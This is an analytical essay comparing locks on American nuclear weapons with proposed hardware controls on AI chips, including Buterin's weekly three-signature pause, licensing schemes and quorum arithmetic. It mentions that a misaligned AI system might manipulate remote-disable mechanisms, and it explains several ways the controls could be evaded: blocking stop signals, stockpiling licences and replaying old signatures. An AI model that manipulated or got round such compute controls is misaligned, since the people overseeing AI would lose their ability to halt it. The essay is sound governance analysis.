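# Authority to Enable versus Authority to Halt in the Control of Nuclear Weapons and AI Compute

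## Permission to start, permission to continue and orders to stop

A society can control a dangerous machine by keeping it off until someone approves its use, or by letting it run and keeping the power to shut it down. Nuclear weapons mostly follow the first pattern. Many American warheads carry a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that disables the arming circuits until someone enters the right code, as the US Department of Defense describes in *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996). In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described something close to the reverse for artificial intelligence (AI), a system in which data-centre chips would stop running unless three international bodies signed a fresh permission every week.

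AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, owners can prevent others from using them, computation is easy to measure, and only a handful of companies can make the chips.

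The locked warhead and the weekly signature both depend on holders, which are people or bodies whose code, signature or vote counts. A holder has authority to enable if they can let something idle start, and authority to halt if they can stop something that is running. The same officials with the same keys could exercise either, so a list of key holders is less informative than it seems. An observer also needs to know the default, which is what happens if no holder acts.

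### Three designs and their defaults

Under a start permission, the holders must approve a thing once before anyone can use it. If they do nothing, it stays off. After approving it, they cannot stop its use unless the design gives them a separate way to do so. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version for AI in which chips begin a large job only when every party has cryptographically signed that particular job. They compare it with PALs. The comparison suits this design because an unsigned training run (the long computation that produces a model) never begins, so nobody loses a service they already had.

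A renewable permission expires unless the holders grant it again. If they do nothing, the permitted activity continues until expiry and then stops. Engineers have sketched several ways to build this into chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as cryptographic keys that each unlock a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that could expire after a set time instead. An operator could carry it to the chip on a physical drive, so the chip would need no internet connection.

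If the authority stops renewing licences, the effect depends on how they are measured. A licence counted in hours runs out as fast on an idle chip as on a busy one, but one counted in operations runs out only through use, so withholding renewal stops the busiest data centres first and may never stop a spare one.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, tie expiry to software updates. A security processor sealed in with the chip would block the chip unless the operator installed an update at regular, adjustable intervals, such as every three months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats periodic licensing as a pause button, because authorities could withhold extensions from chips that had left the factory years earlier. All of these are proposals. Sastry and colleagues (2024), who also discuss a periodically renewed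 licence, described hardware enforcement as highly speculative and its robustness as unproven.

A stop order is a command to cease operation, and the system keeps running unless someone issues one. A law that empowered a minister to close a data centre would rely on stop orders, as would a remote off switch. For a stop order to work, somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act and get the message through while the system is running.

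A single data centre could be subject to all three. It might need a licence to open and weekly signed approval to stay open, and the authorities might be able to ring it in an emergency and order it to shut down.

### Quorums and the counting of silence

With several holders, the design also needs a quorum, meaning that *k* of the *n* holders must agree before a permission or an order takes effect. Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can then block it by refusing, because only *k* − 1 remain. Blocking takes two refusals under a 2-of-3 rule and three under a 5-of-7 rule. Under a 3-of-3 rule it takes only one, so every holder has a veto. Petrie and colleagues leave the choice open, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

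Suppose a data centre can keep running only if three holders all sign to renew its permission. Any one of them can halt it by refusing. Now suppose it runs by default but must stop if any one of the three orders it to. Each holder has the same power to halt it as before, and the two systems behave identically as long as all three are informed and responding. They differ when a holder drops out of contact, for example because a cable fails or a signing key is lost. Under the first system, the permission lapses and the data centre stops, while under the second it keeps running unless another holder orders it to stop.

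| What the three holders do | 3-of-3 renewal | 1-of-3 stop order |
|---|---|---|
| All three want it to run and say so | Runs | Runs |
| One objects and says so | Stops | Stops |
| Two want it to run, one is unreachable | Stops at expiry | Runs |
| All three are unreachable | Stops at expiry | Runs |

A renewal can be paired with a stop order for any number of holders, *n*. Suppose *y* of them consent, *r* refuse and *s* stay silent, so that *y* + *r* + *s* = *n*. Under a renewal with quorum *k*, the activity continues if *y* ≥ *k*. The matching stop order has quorum *n* − *k* + 1, so the activity continues if *r* ≤ *n* − *k*, which is the same as *y* + *s* ≥ *k*. The two conditions are equivalent when nobody is silent. Otherwise they can give different results, because the renewal counts silence as refusal and the stop order counts it as consent.

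A chip that receives no signature cannot distinguish a deliberate refusal from a lost key or a closed office. This probably matters for the holders' conduct as well as for reliability. Under a renewable permission, a holder can halt everything by not signing, without giving a reason, and can even claim that the signature was lost in delivery, whereas a stop order requires the same holder to act under their own name.

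*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, divides an agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them and technical mechanisms. It assesses only the technical feasibility of the mechanisms and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Technical work like this can leave open what the quorum is and how silence is counted, because those questions belong largely to the rules and the institution.

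### False halts and missed halts

A false halt is a stop that no holder intended or that the facts did not warrant. The unreachable holder in the example causes one, as would an intruder with a stolen key or a holder who mistook a harmless test result for a dangerous one. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people or a misaligned AI system might manipulate a mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

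A missed halt is a failure to stop when stopping was warranted. It can happen because the holders never learned of the danger, disagreed about it, or gave an order that did not get through. Renewable permissions produce missed halts too, because a holder who learns of a danger just after signing must wait for the permission to expire, unless the system also allows stop orders.

Most changes that make one error rarer make the other more common. If the renewal quorum is lowered from three holders to two, a single lost key no longer causes a halt, but a single holder who correctly sees a danger can no longer cause one by refusing to sign. A longer period between renewals leaves fewer chances for a signature to go missing, but a warranted refusal takes longer to have an effect. A grace period for late signatures has a similar effect. Replacing the renewal with its matching stop order removes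 the halts caused by silence, including those where the holders are silent because something has gone badly wrong.

The trade-off between false halts and missed halts has exceptions. A spare key or a second line of communication prevents some false halts without causing more missed ones, provided that the spare is as hard to steal as the original. Better evidence about the danger reduces both errors. After exhausting such improvements, a designer must choose which error to prefer.

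In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied a related problem, namely how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions others take against his interests. They fall as more people must agree and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly agrees to be harmed. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. A rational member choosing the rule in advance picks the number that makes the sum of the two lowest.

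The theory applies to halts only by analogy. A 3-of-3 renewal requires unanimity to keep the data centre running, so any one holder can halt it. For halting, the arrangement is therefore at the other end of Buchanan and Tullock's scale, where any one member may order action on behalf of all. They expected external costs to be highest there. In their example, every resident of a town can order repairs to his own street at the general taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets the whole benefit and pays a small share of the cost, so the town spends too much on streets. A holder who would bear little of the cost of an idle data centre has a similar reason to halt it too readily.

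### The cost of unanimity and the reversion point

Unanimity also gives each member a reason to hold out for more. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that when everyone must agree, each person's consent is worth as much to the group as the entire gain from agreement. Each can therefore try to capture that entire gain, and the most stubborn does best. A holder who withholds a needed agreement to gain something in return is a holdout. As members are added, each feels less responsible for a breakdown and concedes less. Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost of bargaining in a sizeable group might approach infinity if one also counts the bargains that never happen.

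Relaxing a unanimity rule even slightly weakens a holdout, because the others can turn to someone else. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, some municipalities allowed an exception to the zoning rules unless 20 per cent of the nearby owners protested. Four-fifths of the owners are much easier to win over than all of them. An owner who refuses a reasonable offer may find too few others willing to join the protest, and end up with nothing.

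How much a holdout can extract depends on what happens if the talks fail. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure, which voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, a fall-back set by law takes effect, which might be last year's budget or nothing. Each voter compares the proposal with the fall-back, so the official proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

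As long as the fall-back is below what the median voter wants to spend, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and can increase it. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve for a new one, even though the best size for the new bridge, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, does not depend on the condition of the old one. Their 1978 paper calls the fall-back the "status quo" or "fall-back position". Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), calls it the reversion point, meaning the outcome if no agreement is reached.

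Romer and Rosenthal discuss sunset laws, which resemble renewable permissions. Under a sunset law, a public programme lapses unless the legislature renews it. The law is meant to get rid of waste, but they suspected that it might sometimes increase it. If most legislators were unwilling to let a programme's budget fall to zero, and the agency that runs the programme still wrote the proposal, the threat of a zero budget would help the agency.

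In that model the gain goes to whoever makes the proposal, and a holder who only refuses to sign has proposed nothing. Explaining the holdout also requires Buchanan and Tullock's point about unanimity. When nobody can replace the refuser, the refuser can demand something in return for signing, much as the superintendent can. The refuser's power depends on how much the others would lose at the reversion point. They can let the permission lapse and wait if they would lose little, but they will give up a great deal to keep it if their hospitals and banks run on the chips. The refuser's own loss also matters, because a threat to stop all the chips is more believable from a country that has few of them.

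The three designs put the reversion point in different places:

- Under a start permission it is the present state of affairs. The others may lose something they hoped for, but nothing that is already running.
- Under a renewable permission it is a shutdown, and the shutdown grows more costly as people come to depend on the machines.
- Under a stop order it is continued operation. If the order needs several holders, those who want a halt must do the persuading. If it needs only one, that holder can threaten to halt unless the others pay, but has to issue the order to make good the threat, whereas a holder who declines to renew has only to wait.

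None of this requires bad faith. Sastry and colleagues observe that shared control over large AI jobs could spread power, by making it harder for anyone to take huge risks alone, or could concentrate it in every party with a veto. From outside, a party that refuses because the danger is real looks much like one that refuses for money. The more the others lose when the work stops, the more a holdout can demand, but the more pressure an honest refuser faces to sign. A system that stops by default could therefore still fail to halt the dangerous work it was built to stop.

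## Permissive action links on American nuclear weapons

For roughly the first fifteen years of the nuclear age, American nuclear weapons had no coded locks. The government controlled their use by limiting who could get near them, and President Harry Truman kept them in civilian custody. In 1948 he told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a history of the president's authority to order a nuclear strike.

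Custody became a weaker safeguard as warhead designs changed and some weapons went to allies. Engineers began to seal the fissile material inside the warhead in advance, which saved time in an emergency but raised the risk of unauthorised use, according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*. The United States also feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but could not, for political reasons, keep enough troops there to stop one. It relied on nuclear weapons instead and shared some with its NATO allies (Bellovin, 2004, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*).

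### American bombs on allied aircraft

American law required the weapons to stay in American custody even when an allied air force was to deliver them. In February 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described this custody at one airfield in a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. Two loaded fighter-bombers stood ready to take off within five minutes. A fence surrounded them, with four guards outside it and one American serviceman inside, and an American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner thought the pilots could take off with the bombs if they wanted to.

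Members of Congress had toured such bases a few months earlier with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retells Agnew's recollection of asking a young American sentry at a West German airfield what he would do if the German pilots ran to their aircraft and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In Wiesner's version, which the security engineer Ross Anderson quotes in *Nuclear Command and Control*, the sentry had intended to shoot the pilot.

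Another safeguard required two keys, one of them American. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had spent six months studying weapon safety, told the February meeting that a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall.

The participants also discussed who should hold the codes if the weapons had locks. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested giving the host country its own code, so that a launch would need both governments. The hardware could also have required signals from NATO's supreme commander, the United States and the host country, which would have been a 3-of-3 start permission. In the end the United States kept the codes to itself.

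Stern wanted each weapon to have a built-in "interlock" that would keep it inert until someone with the key released it. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, assessed the idea in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (July 1961). He distinguished custody (physically guarding a weapon) from control (preventing its unauthorised use). The interlock did not solve the custody problem, because allied troops could still seize a locked weapon, but Pender thought it would probably remove their main motive for seizing one.

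### Kennedy's order and Wiesner's four objectives

After Kennedy took office in January 1961, his administration largely stopped sending warheads to Europe for allied forces, which by then had about 500. It resumed the following spring with a plan for roughly 1,000 more. Kennedy gave top priority to putting locks on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, but officials told Congress that the new warheads would go out before the locks were ready, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). They also wanted little publicity about American custody of bombs on alert aircraft until the locks made it more effective.

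On 29 May 1962 Wiesner sent Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, at a cost of $2.9 million. The widest covered every weapon dispersed to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces, and would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Anderson presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but it came four months before the crisis.

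Wiesner's covering memorandum listed four objectives that a permissive link could serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. Stopping a single "psychotic" individual from using a weapon.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat.
4. Making weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized them by force.

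Wiesner thought existing precautions already met the first objective, at least in part. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, which nobody had yet developed. He based the programme on what the best available equipment could do rather than on any one objective, and concluded that it would probably stop a lone individual and would certainly deter unauthorised use by troops. Anderson writes that officials sold the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, although fear of a rogue American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. The list includes American forces, but Wiesner ranked its items by difficulty, so the order is poor evidence of what worried him most.

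The equipment was simple. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs were hard to fit with this lock, so technicians would instead put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile meant for use near the front.

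He left open who would hold the numbers. It could be any level of command, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held them, the weapon would be as ready for use as before. Kennedy's order therefore required locks but did not settle how much control they would give him.

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority. Installation was still slow. According to Bellovin, some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no locks in 1974, and half of the locks in service in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks.

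### How a PAL works

Public sources establish what a PAL does much better than how it is built. Bellovin searched technical publications and obtained documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and he still knew nothing definite about the inside of one. His best guess was a set of switches in the high-voltage path to the detonators. In outline, the lock works as follows:

1. Troops store, guard and transport the weapon while it is locked, and can load it onto an aircraft in that state. They possess it but cannot arm it.
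2. A higher headquarters holds the code, or the key to an encrypted copy of it, and releases it when the president authorises use.
3. The crew enters the code, and the lock connects the arming circuits.
4. The weapon still will not detonate until an officer deliberately commands its use and, in most designs, its sensors detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of an artillery shell.

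The early codes had four digits, and more recent ones have six or twelve. A single code shared by all weapons would be risky, because a technician servicing one lock might learn it. Anderson describes giving each small batch of weapons its own code, which also lets a president release some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany, and keep the rest locked. Other codes relock a weapon, test it or change its code.

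A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief with enough time could try them all. Newer weapons therefore disable themselves permanently after too many wrong entries. The actual limit is not public, but if it were ten, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one.

Thieves might also try to cut their way past the lock. According to DoD, some warheads have sensors that detect tampering and then disable critical components, which partly meets Wiesner's fourth objective. A separate feature, command disablement, lets people deliberately ruin a warhead. It is the closest thing these weapons have to a stop order, though it applies to a weapon that is already idle. Early PALs were difficult but possible to bypass, and some had false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Bellovin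 found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type.

The two-person rule, a procedure that accompanies the lock, forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. An early version of the lock built the rule into its four-digit code, since each of two custodians was meant to know only two of the digits. Sigma 14 clearance covers ways of defeating the controls on a weapon's use. The Department of Defense bars people who hold it from two-person teams that could give them access to a weapon.

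Adding human checkers reduces errors less than their individual error rates would imply. If five independent checkers each miss one error in ten, all five should miss the same error only once in 100,000 times. Yet in 2007 an American bomber carried six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, after a series of handlers, ground crew and others had skipped their checks or done them badly. Anderson attributes this to people taking less care when they expect others to catch a mistake. The Soviet Union declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring to have the military, the KGB and a political officer watch one another.

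### Always and never

Weapons designers call their basic problem "always/never". A weapon should always work when the president orders its use and should never detonate otherwise. A permissive action link (PAL) serves part of the second aim by guarding against use by people without authority. Separate devices guard against accidents by blocking the detonators until they receive a particular 24-bit signal that a fire or crash is extremely unlikely to produce. That signal is not secret, because these devices are meant to prevent accidents rather than unauthorized use.

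The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought locks would make it harder to ensure that the weapons would "always" work when ordered. In a 1961 paper that Pender quotes, they wrote that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They considered the weapons in Europe adequately safe, given the operational requirements, and saw no need for changes. Bellovin adds that officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them.

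How much a lock reduces readiness depends on how likely the code is to arrive and open it. Suppose the order to fire reaches a crew with probability *a*, and the weapon then works with probability *w*. Without a lock, the chance of a successful ordered strike is *a* × *w*. With one, it is *a* × *c* × *w*, where *c* is the chance that the code also arrives and opens the lock. In his memorandum, Wiesner in effect argued that *c* could be close to one, because the lock was simple enough not to make the weapon less reliable and headquarters could send the code wherever it could send the order.

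That calculation leaves out the case in which no order arrives. A crew can still fire an unlocked weapon on its own judgement, and some officers were counting on this. Stern told the February 1961 meeting that the military did not worry much about losing the top command in a first strike, because aircraft commanders would know as loyal Americans that a war was on and would attack. Pender had the same impression from the Chiefs' paper. He was most disturbed by its apparent assumption that units under attack would use their weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the president. So part of the readiness that the locks threatened was readiness to fire without orders, which Wiesner's third objective was meant to prevent.

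Pender thought the Chiefs' statement about safety and readiness begged the question and posed a false issue. He wanted the military to specify what readiness required, other departments to judge what sacrifices were acceptable in their own fields, and the president to settle disagreements. He also described an electronic interlock that headquarters could release remotely, which might have helped with both safety and readiness. Communications with the field were slow and unreliable at the time, and the release itself could serve as a final warning or an order to fire. Stern thought such a device was some years away.

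The Chiefs were probably right about a given weapon in a given place, since a lock adds one more thing that can fail, but their case was weaker for the force as a whole. According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept PALs because locks let them station small nuclear weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

The military still tries to measure the "always" side. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines how US Strategic Command estimates the performance of its command procedures and weapons, and argues that its methods may overstate how reliable the system would be in war.

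### The dispute over eight zeros

Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force keeps in underground silos, have a related control in the launch system. The crew has to send an "enable" command, which requires a code, before the missile will accept a launch command. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, said that this code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it.

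The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether this was true. The military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The Air Force document for Congress showed a code panel whose switches stood at a repeated "P7". Blair (2015) answered that this was the panel the Air Force had installed in 1977, and he cited its own records:

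- Under the technical manual in force in June 1973, crews kept the eight code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions".
- The launch checklist in that manual had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code.
- The manual of March 1978 added a step for entering an unlock code, the first such reference in a series of manuals going back to 1962.
- The 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a programme called Rivet Save. It removed the enable code from the launch control centres and installed a panel that worked only with a code sent in the launch order.

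Blair's case is strong, but the documents do not prove all of it. The setting for "normal conditions" may not have been the setting for a launch. To argue that the zeros would have stayed in place during a launch, he relies on the step missing from the checklist, his own memory, and what he says thousands of other crew members also remember. The passage he quotes from the command's history does not mention zeros.

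The history does confirm that before Rivet Save the launch centres held the code and had an "independent launch capability". Where the code was kept mattered more for control of the missiles than its digits, since a random number kept in the same room would have given the president no more control than eight zeros. Blair says the Air Force also led Congress to believe that crews had needed a code from outside throughout the 1970s, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the history.

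Strategic Air Command wanted the change because it planned to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on alert more often, and the command proposed letting one member sleep on duty. This weakened the two-person rule, and requiring a code from outside the crew compensated for that. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule. Today the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the Minuteman codes, and after enabling the missile, each member of the two-person crew must give a "launch vote", according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

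### The Navy's missiles

The Navy resisted locks on its submarine-launched ballistic missiles for longer. Kennedy's 1962 order covered bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, but Wiesner's options did not mention missile submarines. For decades afterwards, a submarine's crew had the technical ability to launch without a code from outside. Knight-Boyle writes that crews lost that ability completely in 1997, when the Defense Department finished installing the Trident Coded Control Device. This was 35 years after Kennedy's order and 20 years after the change to Minuteman. Her source is a Pentagon report from February 1995, so the date may have been a forecast, but Bellovin also says a control system was in place by 1997.

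The Navy had better reasons than the other services to fear that a code would not arrive. Bellovin says radio signals reach a deeply submerged submarine at a rate of one bit a minute. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so it would take about 20 minutes to receive, and a twelve-digit code would take about 40. A submarine can receive messages faster nearer the surface, at some risk of being detected. Missile submarines are also meant to survive an attack that destroys the headquarters holding the codes, which is why Britain keeps everything needed for a launch on board its submarines.

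The case for a lock was also arguably weaker at sea. An ally or a terrorist group could seize a bomb at an airfield much more easily than a missile in a submerged American submarine. But Wiesner's worries about a disturbed individual and about a crew acting without orders still applied. The eventual installation of locks suggests that the Defense Department came to think it could address those worries without making the missiles useless in war.

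### Who wants the lock weakened

In peacetime, withholding a PAL's code has almost no downside for the people who hold it. The country wants the weapon to stay unused, so a president who never releases the code disappoints nobody. The government has to buy and service the locks, but even Wiesner's widest option cost only $23.4 million. Withholding the code also gives its holders no bargaining power, because without an agreement the existing peace continues.

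Crews and commanders would urgently need the code in a war, but by then it would be too late to object to the lock. They therefore apply pressure earlier, while officials are choosing the equipment and procedures. Commanders rarely refuse the lock openly, but they can ask to keep the code close to the weapon, as Wiesner's memorandum allowed and as happened at the Minuteman launch centres. A service can also argue that its own weapons are a special case.

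This is easy to overlook in peacetime, because a lock with a code everyone knows looks the same as one with a secret code until someone tries to launch. If Blair is right, Minuteman crews worked for about fifteen years with a lock that stopped none of them, and it caused no incident that would have forced the Air Force to fix it. People would soon notice a faulty lock on a machine they used every day, especially if it kept shutting them out.

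Military users resisted the locks less when they gained something from them. With locks, the Army and Air Force could station weapons nearer the front, and Strategic Air Command could run its missiles with fewer people. Kennedy's order had less effect where the locks offered no such benefit, and twelve years later some of the weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks.

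## The proposed weekly signature for AI chips

Buterin's soft pause would put a lock on machines that run day and night, and three signers would have to reopen it every week.

He proposed it with reservations. *d/acc* sets out his wider programme to speed up defensive technology, such as vaccines and computer security. Critics had told him that this would be too slow if superintelligent AI was only a few years away. His first answer was legal liability for the people who use, deploy and build AI. He would support the soft pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

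### What Buterin proposed

The goal is a standing ability to cut the world's available AI compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. Buterin thinks even one year would be worth a lot, because a society on a wartime footing can get through work that would take a complacent one a century. The design works like this:

- Manufacturers would fit a trusted security chip to industrial-scale AI hardware and leave consumer devices alone.
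- The hardware would keep running only if it received three valid signatures every week.
- Three major international bodies would supply one signature each, and at least one of them would have no military ties.
- The same signatures would work on every device.

Because of the last feature, the signers cannot keep a favoured data centre running while they stop the rest. They might still try to give the week's signatures to one user in secret, so Buterin suggests that the chip could also require proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a public ledger from which every other owner could copy them.

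Buterin wants exemptions from the weekly signature to be difficult mainly because of militaries. He thinks they are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety laws. A legislature can add an exemption to a shutdown law in one sentence, but exempting someone from the weekly signature would require a manufacturer to build different hardware, which random inspections might find. Buterin also prefers limits that apply equally to everyone over export controls, which restrict only the other side. He rejects the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win an AI race and then impose limits on China.

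Buterin would confine the scheme to industrial hardware, hoping to avoid kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. This category is small, as Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. Buterin adds that the nuisance of going online for a weekly signature would discourage extending the scheme to consumers. This argument seems weak, since most laptops and phones already go online far more often than once a week.

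He chose hardware because he expected it to remain a useful target for longer than any particular kind of model. He thought California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, was too specific to the technology of its day, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for $6 million. Even so, he calls the pause a stopgap, because he expects tasks that need a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

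### The shared start switch

Most elements of Buterin's scheme had appeared in print a year earlier. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues discussed a renewable licence with an expiry date and, separately, a "start switch" with several signers for large jobs. Buterin's scheme combines the expiry date of the first with the several signers of the second.

Sastry and colleagues compare only the start switch with PALs, which they describe as needing several authorised people to unlock a weapon. That description fits the two-person rule better than the lock itself, which opens for anyone with the code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of proposed chip controls, makes the comparison with the two-person rule instead. Neither comparison fits a weekly signature well. The two officers in a missile crew serve the same government and gain nothing by refusing to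 act, whereas three international bodies would answer to different governments. The missile also sits idle until both officers act, while the chips would already be running.

In discussing the start switch, Sastry and colleagues warn that well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. A soft pause could directly block progress on AI safety, because safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else.

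They also raise an information problem. A signer has to know something about a training run to judge it, but the developer may want to keep the details secret. A weekly signature partly avoids this because signers never approve individual jobs. They judge whether all the world's AI work, taken together, is safe enough to continue for another week. A signer who objects to one training run can stop it only by stopping all AI work, and will probably tolerate a lot before doing that.

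### How offline licensing works

Engineers call this type of lock offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a minimal version:

1. A regulator issues a small file for one particular chip. The file grants a number of clock cycles (the ticks by which a processor times its work), has a serial number, and carries the regulator's cryptographic signature.
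2. When the chip starts up or exhausts its last licence, its built-in software looks for an unused one. It checks that the file matches the chip, that the serial number is higher than any used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the software permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip work normally.
4. The meter counts down. At zero the chip halts, and it does no more computing until it has another valid licence.

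Petrie would let the chip store several licences, so that a late licence does not interrupt anyone's work. But an owner with stored licences can keep using the chip after the regulator stops issuing new ones. He therefore suggests requiring owners to prove they have used their old licences before they get more.

Petrie and colleagues argue that sending chips an order to stop would not be enough, because the owner controls what information reaches the chips and can block any stop signal. Blocking a renewal would not keep the chips running.

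*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that spreads the lock over thousands of small circuits in each chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and disables it when the circuit's allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. To renew its allowance, each circuit generates a random number for the authoriser to sign. The number is different each time, so an old licence cannot be reused.

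Buterin's signatures are not specific to any chip, which makes them much easier to distribute than individual licences. In an example from Petrie's 2025 paper, a million chips have a thousand circuits each, and every circuit needs two licences a day, or two billion a day in total. Buterin's proposal requires three signatures a week for all chips, and an operator could receive them by radio if the internet failed.

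Making such signatures expire is harder. They stay public forever, so the chip needs a way to detect old ones. If it required only that each set be newer than the last one it had used, a chip that had sat in a warehouse for a year could use 52 old sets, one after another, after the signers had stopped signing. A clock inside the chip would solve this, but it would have to keep time without outside power, and the owner would have a strong incentive to tamper with it. Petrie's random numbers also solve it, but they tie each licence to one device and so lose the all-or-nothing property. Buterin's outline does not address this problem.

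### The hardware in 2026

Nobody has built such a system. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. Off-switches in the chip are on the third step, which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Joint signing by several parties is on the bottom step, as speculative. Its designers have not settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signers, or what should happen when a signer does not respond.

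Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If the companies had started in April 2026, when the survey appeared, the chips would be common enough between late 2031 and 2034.

A weaker version could come sooner. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a demonstration would take about three months and that manufacturers could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year through a software update. The H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, although someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat them. A RAND Corporation design that Ansari describes would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, the upper end of Buterin's range. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is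 political rather than technical, and China already distrusts foreign chips that others might control remotely.

### How often three signers would fail

Suppose each signer fails to deliver in 1 week out of 1,000, or about once in 19 years. Suppose also that these failures are independent across signers and weeks, and that the chips stop whenever they lack a full set of signatures.

A 3-of-3 rule requires three signatures a week, or 156 a year. If each signature has a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.999¹⁵⁶, or 85.5 per cent. The chance of at least one false halt is therefore about 14.5 per cent a year and 79 per cent over ten years. If the same three signers had to authorise a single missile launch, the authorisation would fail only 0.3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999³). The risk is higher for the chips because they need authorisation 52 times a year.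 For the yearly risk of a false halt to fall to 1 per cent, each signer could miss only one week in about 300 years.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, two signers have to fail in the same week. That happens about three times in a million weeks, which gives a yearly risk of about 0.016 per cent.

When the danger is real, however, the 3-of-3 rule works better. Suppose each signer has a 50 per cent chance of signing when they should refuse, again independently. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chips keep running only if all three make this mistake, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two mistakes are enough, so the chips keep running 50 per cent of the time.

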